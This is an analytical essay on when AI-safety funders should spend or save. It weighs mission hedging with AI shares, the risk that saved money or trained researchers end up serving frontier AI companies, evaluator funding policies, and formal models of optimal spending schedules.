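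The lock-up adds to the exposure. It mostly prevents an Anthropic employee who wants to fund safety research this winter from doing so. Until spring, the amount that employee can later give rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, which dropped 8.5% on the second day of trading. Six months of this won't change many people's values. The more important test comes when the restrictions end and employees can choose whether to keep their shares.

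### Mission hedging

The founders' pledge shows how closely the value of these savings follows AI progress. The pledge was worth about $38 billion at the $380 billion valuation of Anthropic's February 2026 fundraising. It was worth nearly $80 billion by late October, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and $112 billion three weeks later. Investors paid more because Anthropic's models had become more capable and more widely used.

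The Public Benefit Fund is designed to amplify this pattern. Anthropic's board may add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price stays 50% above the last milestone for long enough, starting from the offer price. At $124.50 a share, 42% above the closing price on November 23, the fund could therefore hold about $150 billion, twice its present value (own calculation).

Mission hedging is the argument that a safety funder should want to own shares in AI companies. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017) introduced the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, which asks how much a foundation should invest in companies whose activities it opposes. She argued that the foundation may want to own more of them than an ordinary investor would, because they pay best when they are doing the most harm, which is when the foundation most needs money. A climate charity, for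 instance, might own oil shares. Hauke Hillebrandt (2018) extended the argument to other causes in *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*. A safety funder that owns AI companies would have the most money if AI advances fast and the danger is greatest.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely over the next five years (own illustration). A dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. A funder has $100 million, and an index fund would turn it into $150 million either way. AI shares would turn it into $250 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow, which is also $150 million on average.

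| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good done per dollar | 3 | 1 | |
| Index fund | $150 million | $150 million | 300 million units |
| AI shares | $250 million | $50 million | 400 million units |

The AI shares do a third more good than the index fund with the same average return, because most of the money arrives in the scenarios where each dollar does more good. The expected good is the average size of the pot times the average good per dollar, plus the covariance of the two, which measures how much they rise and fall together. That comes to 150 × 2 + 100 = 400 for the AI shares and 150 × 2 = 300 for the index fund, whose covariance is zero.

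This example assumes that the last million does as much good as the first. If returns instead diminish at the rate η used earlier, the funder does best with 3^(1/η) times as much money in the fast world as in the slow one (own derivation). With η = 1, it should put 75% of its money in AI shares, which gives it $225 million in the fast world and $75 million in the slow one. With η = 2, it should put 40% in AI shares, which gives it about $190 million and $110 million. So even on assumptions that favor hedging, a large funder should keep a good part of its money elsewhere, whereas the OpenAI Foundation and the Public Benefit Fund each have nearly everything in one company.

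### Why the hedge may fail

Much depends on whether a safety dollar does more good when AI advances fast. Manifund's crowding point suggests it may not, because future safety donors would all become rich at the same time. Suppose a dollar does only 0.5 units of good in the fast world, because the field has more money than it can use, and still 1 unit in the slow world. The index fund then does 112.5 million units of good and the AI shares only 87.5 million (own calculation). Under those conditions, a donor should own assets that do well when AI disappoints, because other donors will be short of money then.

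I think the most serious objection to a new, independent donor buying AI shares today is that the field as a whole is already hedged, perhaps too heavily, so the donor would add to a position that others already hold. The case for hedging was better in 2017, when AI-safety funders held few such shares.

The hedge also works only if the money arrives while it can still affect the outcome. If AI systems improve very quickly, share prices may jump only months before a crisis, and a funder would have to sell, find projects and make grants in that time. A donor whose shares are in a lock-up can't sell until it ends. Forethought argues that AI workers would let grantees use money much faster, and if that is right, the difficulty largely disappears.

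The share price is also a poor measure of danger. It reflects the profits that investors expect, and AI companies could become very profitable because their systems turned out to be safe. They could also lose much of their value if a government stopped their most dangerous work, or after a serious accident, which would make safety money scarce just when governments were ready to listen. A single company's shares can fall while the wider market rises. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose about 6% on news from the chipmaker Nvidia, and Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. A funder who wants to bet on AI progress would do better with a broad collection of companies, including chipmakers, than with the one that employs its donors.

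The usual models of mission hedging also leave out how owning the shares affects the owner. In the first example, AI shares did a third more good than the index fund. That advantage disappears if owning them raises the chance of capture over the five years by 25 percentage points when captured money is lost, or by 12.5 points when k = 1 (own calculation, assuming no risk of capture with the index fund). An increase that large is unlikely for a foundation whose trustees have no ties to the companies, but plausible for an employee whose friends, salary and savings all come from the same company.

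Somebody who accepts these objections might still hold a modest amount of AI shares. If so, it makes sense to buy existing shares rather than newly issued ones, since they provide almost the same hedge without financing much frontier development. It also makes sense to let a manager who isn't involved in grantmaking hold them.

### Should the OpenAI Foundation be spending tens of billions a year?

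Critics of the OpenAI Foundation think that its $1 billion of grants in 2026 is far too little, and that it should give away $25 billion within about two years. They argue that it should spend faster whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing quickly, the foundation can give away a great deal and still end up richer. If OpenAI's technology transforms the world, the foundation will be enormously rich, but its money may no longer matter. And if the company fails, the foundation will wish it had sold its shares. An 85% fall in their value would leave it with about $25 billion (own calculation), barely enough to meet its existing commitment.

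The reply is that the foundation would be selling a growing endowment too early. Most grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. And if OpenAI succeeds in building AI that can do most human work, the foundation may be holding part of humanity's inheritance, so selling the shares before they reach their full value could be very costly.

The figures in this reply can be used against it. Growing a hundredfold in six years means more than doubling every year, and would turn $167 billion into $16.7 trillion. If the foundation gave away $20 billion at the end of each year, it would still have about $15 trillion after six years (own calculation). The $120 billion of grants would have reduced the final sum by $1.7 trillion, but the last $1.7 trillion of $16.7 trillion might buy little, since a foundation that already struggles to spend $1 billion well would surely struggle more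 with trillions. This calculation helps the critics only if returns diminish steeply. If AI workers could put trillions to good use, the patient side would have a point.

A more practical argument for the slower pace is that it takes years to learn to give well on this scale. Coefficient Giving, with an experienced staff, has directed a little more than $8 billion since 2014. The critics want a foundation with a new team to give more than that every year. Some recipients, such as charities that send cash to poor households, could absorb the money, but AI safety couldn't. A sudden $20 billion would be more than ten times the field's spending for 2026, so most of it would have to go to other causes. One sympathetic proposal is for the foundation to publish giving targets that rise quickly to 5% of its assets by 2028, which would be about $8 billion a year on its 2025 assets.

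The foundation could sell shares now and spend the money later, though both sides tend to treat the two as one decision. For example, it could sell $20 billion of shares this year, grant $3 billion, and put the rest in an index fund. That would protect most of the money from a collapse of OpenAI, reduce the conflict of interest, and leave time to learn. Investors bought nearly $120 billion of Anthropic's shares in one offering, so a market for sales of that size seems to exist. The foundation's remaining reason to hold would be a belief that OpenAI's shares will beat the market, which they may well do. But most of the people making that judgment would be OpenAI's own directors, who also answer to the company's staff and investors, and a large sale could lower the price of the shares those groups hold.

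## Does early spending on safety-only institutions lower the risk or raise it?

A funder who doubts that the future holders of saved money will keep to its purpose can grant it now, since nobody can redirect money that a charity has already spent. But a researcher paid with that money can later join a capabilities team, and the methods they published can improve AI products. Granting early ends the risk of capture while the money is being held, but it brings forward the risk of this kind of grantee drift.

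Safety-only institutions build no frontier systems, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. They have no capabilities work to expand, so they should drift away from safety less often, although their staff can still leave for frontier AI companies.

### What early money builds

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by students connected with Stanford. The project grew into MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced AI-safety mentors for about twelve weeks. According to Coefficient Giving, the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the program had trained 446 people by the start of 2026, and some of them had founded safety organizations.

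An early grant that compounds like this lowers the growth factor, R. If R falls below 1, the funder should spend now even if there were no risk of capture. But Coefficient Giving chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, and the average small grant to a student project in 2019 surely did less.

Broader evidence suggests that such programs bring people into AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific project of this kind as one of the most important factors in their choice of career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, relies partly on such surveys and argues that many recent hires at large safety organizations would do more good by building up the field. But the survey covered people in AI safety, so it would have missed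 anyone whom a training program had helped into capabilities work.

A larger independent field also gives safety researchers somewhere to work besides a company. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025. Ajeya Cotra is now at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Tom Davidson is at Forethought, and Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive was sad to lose them but took it as a good sign that more places now do this work.

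Whether researchers can do useful work outside the companies depends on the subject. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said he thinks people who study the inner workings of models can do excellent research on freely downloadable ones, which are about as capable as the best models were a short time ago. Research on how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one needs newer models, so some safety researchers will always have a good reason to join a frontier company.

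### Who may pay an evaluator

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Most of its funding is gifts from foundations, pooled funds and individuals. Its rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. By March 2026, METR was telling reporters that its practice was much stricter than its written rule.

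METR still depends on the companies for free use of their models, and Barnes listed this dependence among METR's conflicting incentives. A company that disliked a METR report could restrict that access.

Epoch AI made the opposite choice. Its *Our Funding* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and Epoch acknowledges there that many of its projects may help advance the state of the art. It looks for projects that it can publish with full editorial control. It also aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients.

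That last rule shows a drawback of METR's policy. Because the companies don't pay METR, its donors pay for the assessments, and a company gets a careful outside test for little more than the cost of providing access. Epoch avoids this subsidy but has clients it may not want to lose. A donor who fears capture will probably prefer METR's arrangement, since a subsidy is easier to see and limit than a reluctance to offend clients.

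Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found no public policy on gifts from frontier-company staff at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI, all of which work on AI safety. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses such gifts. Whether to accept them became a more pressing question in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its rules for handling dangerous models and called for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

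These rules affect the timing of gifts. Jeff Kaufman argued for giving early on the assumption that a charity short of money today will have plenty once AI-company staff start to donate. METR can't take their money, so it may be nearly as short of funds in 2028 as it is now. If donors with no financial stake in a frontier AI company wait to give, their money will therefore keep more of its value at METR than at a charity that accepts gifts from everyone. They could reasonably fund the charities without such rules now and save something for the ones that have them.

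### How safety grants can help the companies

The main worry, raised by critics of training programs, was that these programs would draw in people who ended up advancing AI capabilities. MATS called this concern real and important in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). MATS alumni now make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Nonprofits struggle to compete for the same people. Coefficient Giving says some candidates for its grantmaking jobs think they could do about as much good on a company's safety team, where they could earn millions of dollars a year.

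Early safety spending also produces founders. By MATS's count, about 10% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. A start-up with investors needs something to sell, and customers may pay more for a capable product than for a safe one. The Mechanize founders also went from a nonprofit to a start-up, although they never belonged to a safety-only institution. One successful founder could do more to advance AI than dozens of ordinary hires, but a headcount gives each person equal weight.

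Safety methods sometimes speed up AI even when nobody changes jobs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei developed it to steer models toward what people want, but it also made models useful enough to sell. Kidd, who thinks all safety work is capabilities work to some degree, believes RLHF helped set off the ChatGPT boom. He is about 50–50 on whether it sped up AI needlessly. The idea was already in circulation, so he thinks someone else would soon have developed it. He also thinks the safety field was too small at the time to do much with an extra year or two.

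If he is right, counting careers misses part of the harm from safety grants. This harm should be smallest for work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as abstract theory or research on how to verify an international treaty. Work that makes today's products more reliable helps companies most, and they would probably have paid for much of it themselves.

Safety researchers also lend a company credibility when they join it. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic for a similar job. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that a company's safety record was becoming important in the competition for AI talent, alongside pay and computing power. Capabilities engineers may also prefer an employer that looks careful.

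A common reply to these worries is that the safety field is so small that it gains more from a new recruit than the capabilities field does. A defender of MATS imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers, 1,000 safety researchers, and a program that sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers still falls from 10:1 to 7:1. If powerful AI arrives after a fixed amount of capabilities work, it comes about 5% sooner, but safety researchers get 43% more done before then (own calculation). On these numbers, ten recruits to capabilities cancel out one recruit to safety, so k for a trained person is 0.1. Someone at MATS commented that the number is nearer a hundred, which would make k 0.01.

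The arithmetic treats all researchers as equal and counts all safety work as useful. Anyone who thinks most of that work merely makes products easier to sell will get a much higher k. But holding the safety field back doesn't seem to have helped either. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that argued against rapid growth because it might dilute the field's quality, but the frontier companies kept growing two- or threefold a year.

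### Where the people go

The most useful survey of careers dates from early to mid 2024, when 72 alumni of MATS's first four programs, or 46% of the total, described their current work. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% were working or interning on AI safety, and another 29% were doing AI safety research independently. One person, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied that September, after the cutoff. Including them would raise the share to 4.1%, but MATS thinks that would be misleading because it also excluded other alumni who replied late.

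One person out of 72 is weak evidence. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be as high as about 7.5% (own calculation). They probably weren't, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys. If a tenth of the 85 or so who didn't reply were working on capabilities, the overall share would be about 6%. None of the alumni had been out of the program for much more than two years, while the famous cases of possible capture took two to three years to appear.

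Newer figures are less detailed. MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 graduates work directly in AI safety or security, but it doesn't say what the rest do. The same comment from inside MATS says that alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% are in capabilities work and 10% are doing something else (own calculation). A researcher who reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, counted about 30 people at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The researcher did this quickly, partly with AI tools, and some of the people were still in the programs.

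| Who | Share | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 MATS alumni, 2024 | 1.4% in capabilities work, or 4.1% with two late replies | More than half didn't answer |
| 647 people from nine fellowships | 4.5% at frontier companies outside safety teams | Quick judgments from profiles |
| MATS alumni in either kind of role | 11% in capabilities roles | A ratio from a forum comment, with no published count |
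| MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 | 20% not working directly in safety or security | Nothing on where they went |

In all of these figures, people on a company's safety team generally count as doing safety work. A donor who thinks such teams mostly help sell products would want to know what share of alumni work at frontier companies in any role. MATS tried to collect this in a survey of 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, which it describes as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful people. Between 50% and 100% of each cohort's respondents were listed as working at a "frontier lab", a term MATS didn't define, and these figures are too high to rely on. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills and 30 named a stronger résumé, both of which would be just as useful in a capabilities job.

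If a donor counts company safety teams as safety work, the evidence suggests that roughly 5% to 10% of trainees drift into capabilities work within a few years of a training program. The rate may be different at established institutions, but no published count covers their staff.

### From the funder to the company

Some of the people who move are former grantmakers. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, explaining in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He now works at Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded.

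Joe Carlsmith's move is the best documented because he wrote down his reasons and his doubts. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder, where he came to lead a team that studied the risks of AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the principles it should follow. He thought this might be the best way for him to help.

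Carlsmith believes that Anthropic is probably good for the world. Frontier companies can do things that outsiders can't, such as giving credible evidence of danger, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks this outweighs its part in speeding up the race, although he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks that a safety researcher can do good inside a company that does harm overall, so his decision to work at Anthropic didn't depend on being right about the company.

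He took several objections to his move seriously. Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that the field may come to think alike and depend too heavily on one company, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem. His new colleagues might change his views, and he didn't want to promise otherwise. People might read the move as an endorsement, so he stated that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

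The most heated discussion was about Carlsmith's shares. A reader argued that somebody who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the shares for now and keep reviewing the decision. He accepted them partly to donate some of the money and partly for his own freedom and his family. Another Anthropic employee doubted that the shares mattered much and thought that social surroundings and a secure, high-status job put more pressure on Carlsmith's judgment. If so, a nonprofit that refuses company donations addresses only part of the problem, because its staff may still have friends at the companies.

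Carlsmith's move isn't clearly grantee drift, since deciding how a powerful AI system should behave is safety work on most definitions. Someone who thinks the main effect of good behavior is to make a model sell better would see it as closer to drift. Either way, a frontier company gained expertise that a safety funder had paid for. This is only one case, and people who move for less thoughtful reasons rarely publish their reasons.

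### Adding grantee drift to the comparison

The two-date formula counted a dollar spent today as worth exactly 1, but that dollar can go wrong too. Let G be the chance that money granted now ends up serving capabilities work through the grantee, and G′ the same chance for money granted after the wait. If grantee drift does the same damage as capture, a dollar spent now is worth

1 − G × (1 + k)

A saved dollar first has to escape capture and then faces the drift of the later grantee, so it is worth (own derivation)

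R × [(1 − H) × (1 − G′ × (1 + k)) − H × k]

Suppose R is 1.2, k is 0.5, and G and G′ are both 5%. Spending now is worth 0.925, and saving is worth 1.11 if there is no risk of capture. Spending now is worth more than saving once H, the chance of capture over the whole wait, passes about 11%. Without any grantee drift, that threshold would also be about 11%.

| Today's grantees (G) | Later grantees (G′) | Spending now wins once H passes |
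| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 10.8% |
| 15% | 15% | 10.1% |
| 15% | 5% | 19.6% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.3% |

Equal drift nearly cancels out of the comparison between giving now and giving later because the saver has to give the money to somebody eventually. If every grantee has a 5% chance of turning to capabilities work, every granted dollar loses 7.5% of its value, whether it goes out this year or in five years. The cancellation isn't exact because capture during the wait does the same damage as before, while the saved money could do less good. If captured money is merely lost (k = 0), equal drift cancels exactly.

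So a donor who cites drift as a reason to wait has to show that today's grantees will drift more than later ones, not just that grantees sometimes drift. Today's grantees might drift more because they have longer to do it. At 2.3% a year, a grantee funded today has a 15% chance of drifting within seven years, while one funded five years from now has about a 5% chance by the same date. The fourth row of the table shows this case, in which H must exceed about 20% for spending now to be better than waiting.

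That row probably overstates the case for waiting. A researcher who leaves for a company in year six has usually done five years of safety work. If grantees who drift do half of their intended good beforehand, the threshold falls from 20% to 15%. If a drifting person also does much less damage than a captured dollar, with a k of 0.1, the threshold falls to 13% (own calculations).

The reverse pattern is at least as worrying for a saver. AI companies may be richer and more attractive in five years, and a funder in a hurry may choose grantees less carefully. With G at 5% and G′ at 15%, saving loses almost all its advantage, even if the money is safe during the wait. But a patient funder has more time to learn which institutions keep their staff and their independence.

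Career data also need to be corrected for people who would have gone to an AI company without the safety program. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on Schneier on Security, describes a wide flow of university researchers into industry and reports that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. If 10% of a program's participants would have gone into capabilities work without it and only 5% do so after it, the program has kept people out of capabilities work, and it would be a mistake to count the 5% as harm it caused. MATS's alumni survey has a small example, a former machine-learning engineer who thought that staying in the old job would have made them a better engineer. Nobody has measured how often comparable people who never joined such a program go into capabilities work.

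### Protecting other people's savings

An independent institution may also lower H for funders who never gave to it. A foundation's trustees deciding whether to fund a frontier company can consult an evaluator that the company doesn't pay. Former staff of a nonprofit that is turning into a business can more easily object in public if other safety employers would hire them. Outside groups can also change what companies do. METR developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many AI companies have since adopted policies based on it.

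The same policies may raise the hazard, though, because a trustee who sees a company with published safeguards and respected outside testers may feel more comfortable funding it. The overall effect could be to raise or lower the hazard, and no one has tried to measure it.

Even a small effect on H would matter, because it applies to a lot of money. Suppose a donor is considering giving $10 million to a new institution, while other funders are holding $1 billion for safety. With R at 1.2, k at 0.5, and H, G and G′ all at 5%, the $10 million would do slightly more good if saved. But lowering H by one percentage point on the other funders' $1 billion would do as much good as about $17 million of safety spending today. To make up for the loss from not saving, the institution would need to lower H by only 0.06 percentage points (own calculation).

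The donor who pays for the institution may not see it that way. If this donor has another $50 million in savings and counts only the benefit to that money, the institution has to lower H by about 1.2 points, 20 times as much. Each funder then has reason to let somebody else build it. A donor who cares only about the result would count the whole benefit, but most funders trust their own judgment more than others', so they value $1 protected in someone else's fund at less than $1 in their own.

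If early institutions reduce the risk, they strengthen the case for other funders to save. Some funders could therefore build institutions now while others wait, and those who wait would have good reason to help pay for them.

### An endowment is still savings

A funder who endows an institution gives it a large sum to invest and spend over many years, so most of the money remains unspent after the donor has given it away. Until the institution spends it, that money is exposed to capture in the same way as savings in a foundation, except that a different board controls it. Whether the endowment lowers the risk therefore depends on whether capture is more likely at the institution or at the donor.

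An evaluator that accepts no company money and whose staff hold no AI shares may well be a safer holder of the funds than a donor with friends and investments in the industry. But its board can change the rules, and a large endowment would give outsiders more reason to seek influence over the board. The money can also end up partly in AI shares after it leaves the donor's portfolio. Epoch AI, for example, puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, because any gains would arrive when its work matters most, which is the argument for mission hedging.

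The difference between paying upfront and paying yearly is clearest when the institution changes course. Suppose a donor commits $50 million to an institution that spends $5 million a year and turns to capabilities work after three years. If the donor paid it all upfront, the institution has about $35 million, plus returns, left to spend on capabilities work. If the donor paid yearly, the donor still has that money. Coefficient Giving seems to prefer installments for Epoch, which lists a payment of $22.7 million in October 2026, a third of the three-year renewal.

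Yearly payments also carry a risk, because they give an institution reason not to upset its funder. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Whether or not that is true, an institution that criticizes AI companies has less to fear from a funder that owns AI shares if it already has ten years of money in the bank. An endowment protects the institution if the donor's priorities drift, but paying in installments lets the donor stop if the institution drifts.

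The size of the endowment also matters. An evaluator that spends $20 million a year would need a $400 million endowment to operate indefinitely on 5% of it a year, and $400 million is more than a fifth of what the whole AI-safety field will spend in 2026. Ten years of funding would cost about $160 million if the money earns 5% (own calculation), and three years would cost less than $60 million. Three years is long enough for an evaluator to publish an unwelcome report and find new funders if it loses the old ones. The donor could make each further year of funding depend on simple conditions, such as no frontier training, no company money and no AI shares. It could also require an institution that breaks these conditions to give any unspent money to another safety charity.

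## How much should capture weigh beside the other reasons to spend early or late?

So far, the growth factor, R, has combined investment returns, other donors' plans and the arrival date of powerful AI, any of which might matter more than capture. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to model them separately. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

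### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can save the money or spend it on research or influence. Research covers technical knowledge, trained people and models that the safety field controls. Influence is a say in how others build AI, through friendships at AI companies or laws.

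Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The 20% is roughly how fast the fortunes behind effective altruism had grown since 2015, so it includes new donors as well as investment returns.

Spending has diminishing returns. A year's new research is proportional to that year's research budget raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget produces 1.23 times as much research. For influence the power is 0.2, so doubling the budget produces 1.15 times as much. In the Ramsey model, these powers correspond to an η of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence (own derivation).

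The stock of research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. The stock of influence loses 25% a year, and so half of it in 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to safety people may stop being the ones that matter. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook guesses that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

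Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. Each can partly replace the other, but a good safety technique does little if no company uses it. Preparedness then sets the chance that AGI goes well:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance is 50%, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around it. More work helps a lot near S₀, but barely helps far below it, where the problem is nowhere near solved, or far above it.

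Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the model multiplies the chance that it arrives in each year by the chance of success if it does, discounts later years, and adds the results. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in 2035 and preparedness by then gives a 40% chance of success, that year contributes 2 percentage points before discounting. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. On that schedule, one more dollar adds the same amount to the total whether it goes to research, influence or savings.

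### The advice from 2022

The best schedules spend the following shares of the fund each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030. Where the paper's text gives two figures for the same case, the table shows both.

| Even chance of AGI by | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6% to 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases 35%. The actual rate was at most about 3%.

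Because of the S-shaped curve, harder problems call for faster spending if AGI comes soon and slower spending if it comes late. A funder at the flat bottom of the curve gets little for its money until it has done enough work to reach the steep part. With decades to go, it can save until it has enough money to get there, but with eight years to go, it has to start now. For the same reason, a funder with a tenth of the money should save more, and one with ten times the money should spend a much larger share.

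Good timing helps less than these differences suggest. With medium difficulty and an even chance of AGI by 2040, the best schedule does 15% better than spending 4% a year forever. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, it does less than 2% better. Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for the spending rules that worked best on average. The best fixed rule was to spend 4% to 6% a year, and the best rule with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterward. He warned that he had run few samples.

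The model's discount rate mainly represents the risk of other catastrophes that would make the safety work pointless. Cook and Corlouer tried rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% a year, and found that higher rates led to faster spending. At those rates, a success in 2040 counts for 91%, 70% and 41% as much as one in 2022, respectively (own calculation). In the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader called 2% much too high if it covers only dangers unrelated to AI. A lower rate would slightly weaken the case for spending faster.

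The same reader was puzzled by a second version of the model, in which the funder builds up a stock of people, skills and trust and then draws it down for urgent work. Urgent spending in this version peaks after the most likely year for AGI. That is odd advice for someone who thinks AGI is the deadline, though it can make sense if the stock is still growing faster than the remaining chance of AGI is shrinking. The result also depends on the stock growing by 20% to 40% a year.

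Cook and Corlouer acknowledge several limits of their model. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his guesses, "sometimes no more". It largely leaves out research that other people pay for, which they consider its biggest weakness for anyone who expects AGI to take a long time. In the model, returns to spending never improve, although early grants can create better opportunities later, and the funder can't delay AGI. The search also doesn't always find the best spending schedule.

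They also tested a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is a known, short time away. Being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months raised the total score by 36%. Trammell found an error in this part of the model that makes the value of last-minute spending depend on whether one counts in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook accepted the criticism and pointed out that the main results assume no alarm.

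### Adding capture to the model

Cook and Corlouer left out capture, and there are three places where one could try to add it.

Adding the risk of capture to the discount rate, as the Ramsey model does for the risk of a single seizure, gives the wrong answer here because research the funder has already bought survives the seizure. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in ten years and the hazard of capture is 3% a year. Adding 3 points to the discount rate lowers the value of success by 26% however the funder spends, so it doesn't change when to spend. But holding a dollar for nine years exposes it to a 24% chance of capture, which spending it today avoids (own derivation).

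Capture is better modeled as a lower growth rate of money. If capture slowly drains 3% of the fund a year, growth falls from 20% to 17%, a small change compared with Cook's range of 5% to 40%. When he and Corlouer tried slower growth, the best schedule spent a smaller share each year, probably because a poorer funder needs longer to save enough to reach the steep part of the curve. A single seizure instead favors spending sooner, because it makes each saved dollar less valuable without shrinking the fund beforehand.

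By their figures, a seizure also does more damage than a leak. The model's score is 0.317 with the full $4 billion they assumed, 0.219 with half the money, and 0.031 with a thousandth of it. So a 10% chance of losing nearly everything on the first day lowers the score by 9%, while losing a tenth of the money for certain lowers it by about 5%. A 14% chance of losing nearly everything would lower it about as much as the poor schedule of spending 4% a year forever (own calculations).

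Grantee drift should be counted in the decay rates. If 2% of trained researchers a year leave for capabilities work, research decays at 5% a year instead of 3%, and its half-life falls from 23 years to 14. For influence, which already decays at 25%, the half-life only falls from 2.8 years to 2.6 (own calculation). Cook and Corlouer found cases where a funder should hurry to buy influence even though it decays quickly, because research is a poor substitute for it, so faster decay is not always a reason to wait.

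The model leaves out the harm that captured money does. Captured money would just disappear, as if k were 0. Including the harm would require letting captured money bring AGI forward, but the model holds the arrival date fixed.

A researcher who studies how donors should use their money guesses that an extra $1 billion for safety nonprofits now would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. For a rough calculation, suppose that each further year of preparation adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success. Then $100 million of safety work does as much good as a little under three extra days of preparation, and $100 million of captured money does equal harm (k = 1) if it brings AGI forward by the same amount. If frontier developers spend $200 billion a year and progress is proportional to spending, another $100 million brings AGI forward by about four hours,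 so k is about 0.07. If the money instead starts a company that speeds up the leaders by a month, k is about 11 (own illustration).

### A model that never spends more than 5%

Michael Dickens, whose work on discount rates supplied the Ramsey formula, has also modeled AI timelines, and his results favor much more patient spending. In his model, making AGI safe takes some unknown total amount of research spending. If donors have spent that much by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can use any remaining money for other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend.

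If AGI is very unlikely this decade, funders should spend nothing yet. Once the most likely dates are within a few decades, they should spend about 3% a year. Even with a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, they should spend only 5% a year in the first decade. If the median date is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Much of the difference between Dickens's results and those of Cook and Corlouer comes from Dickens counting leftover money as valuable. In an earlier draft he gave it no value, and the best plan was then to spend far more each decade, in some cases the whole fund at once. Cook thinks money will most likely be useless after AGI, which would support faster giving. A donor who expects to spend a large sum well in a world with superhuman AI should lean toward Dickens's figures.

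### Inputs that 2026 has overtaken

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the safety field had $4 billion to draw on, with a plausible range of $1 billion to $15 billion. About half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed a few weeks later. Today the charitable money tied to OpenAI and Anthropic is worth about $420 billion for all causes. Two people have estimated the present value of all the money that will ever be available for AI safety, one at about $40 billion and the other at about $100 billion. Both figures are guesses about what thousands of shareholders will decide.

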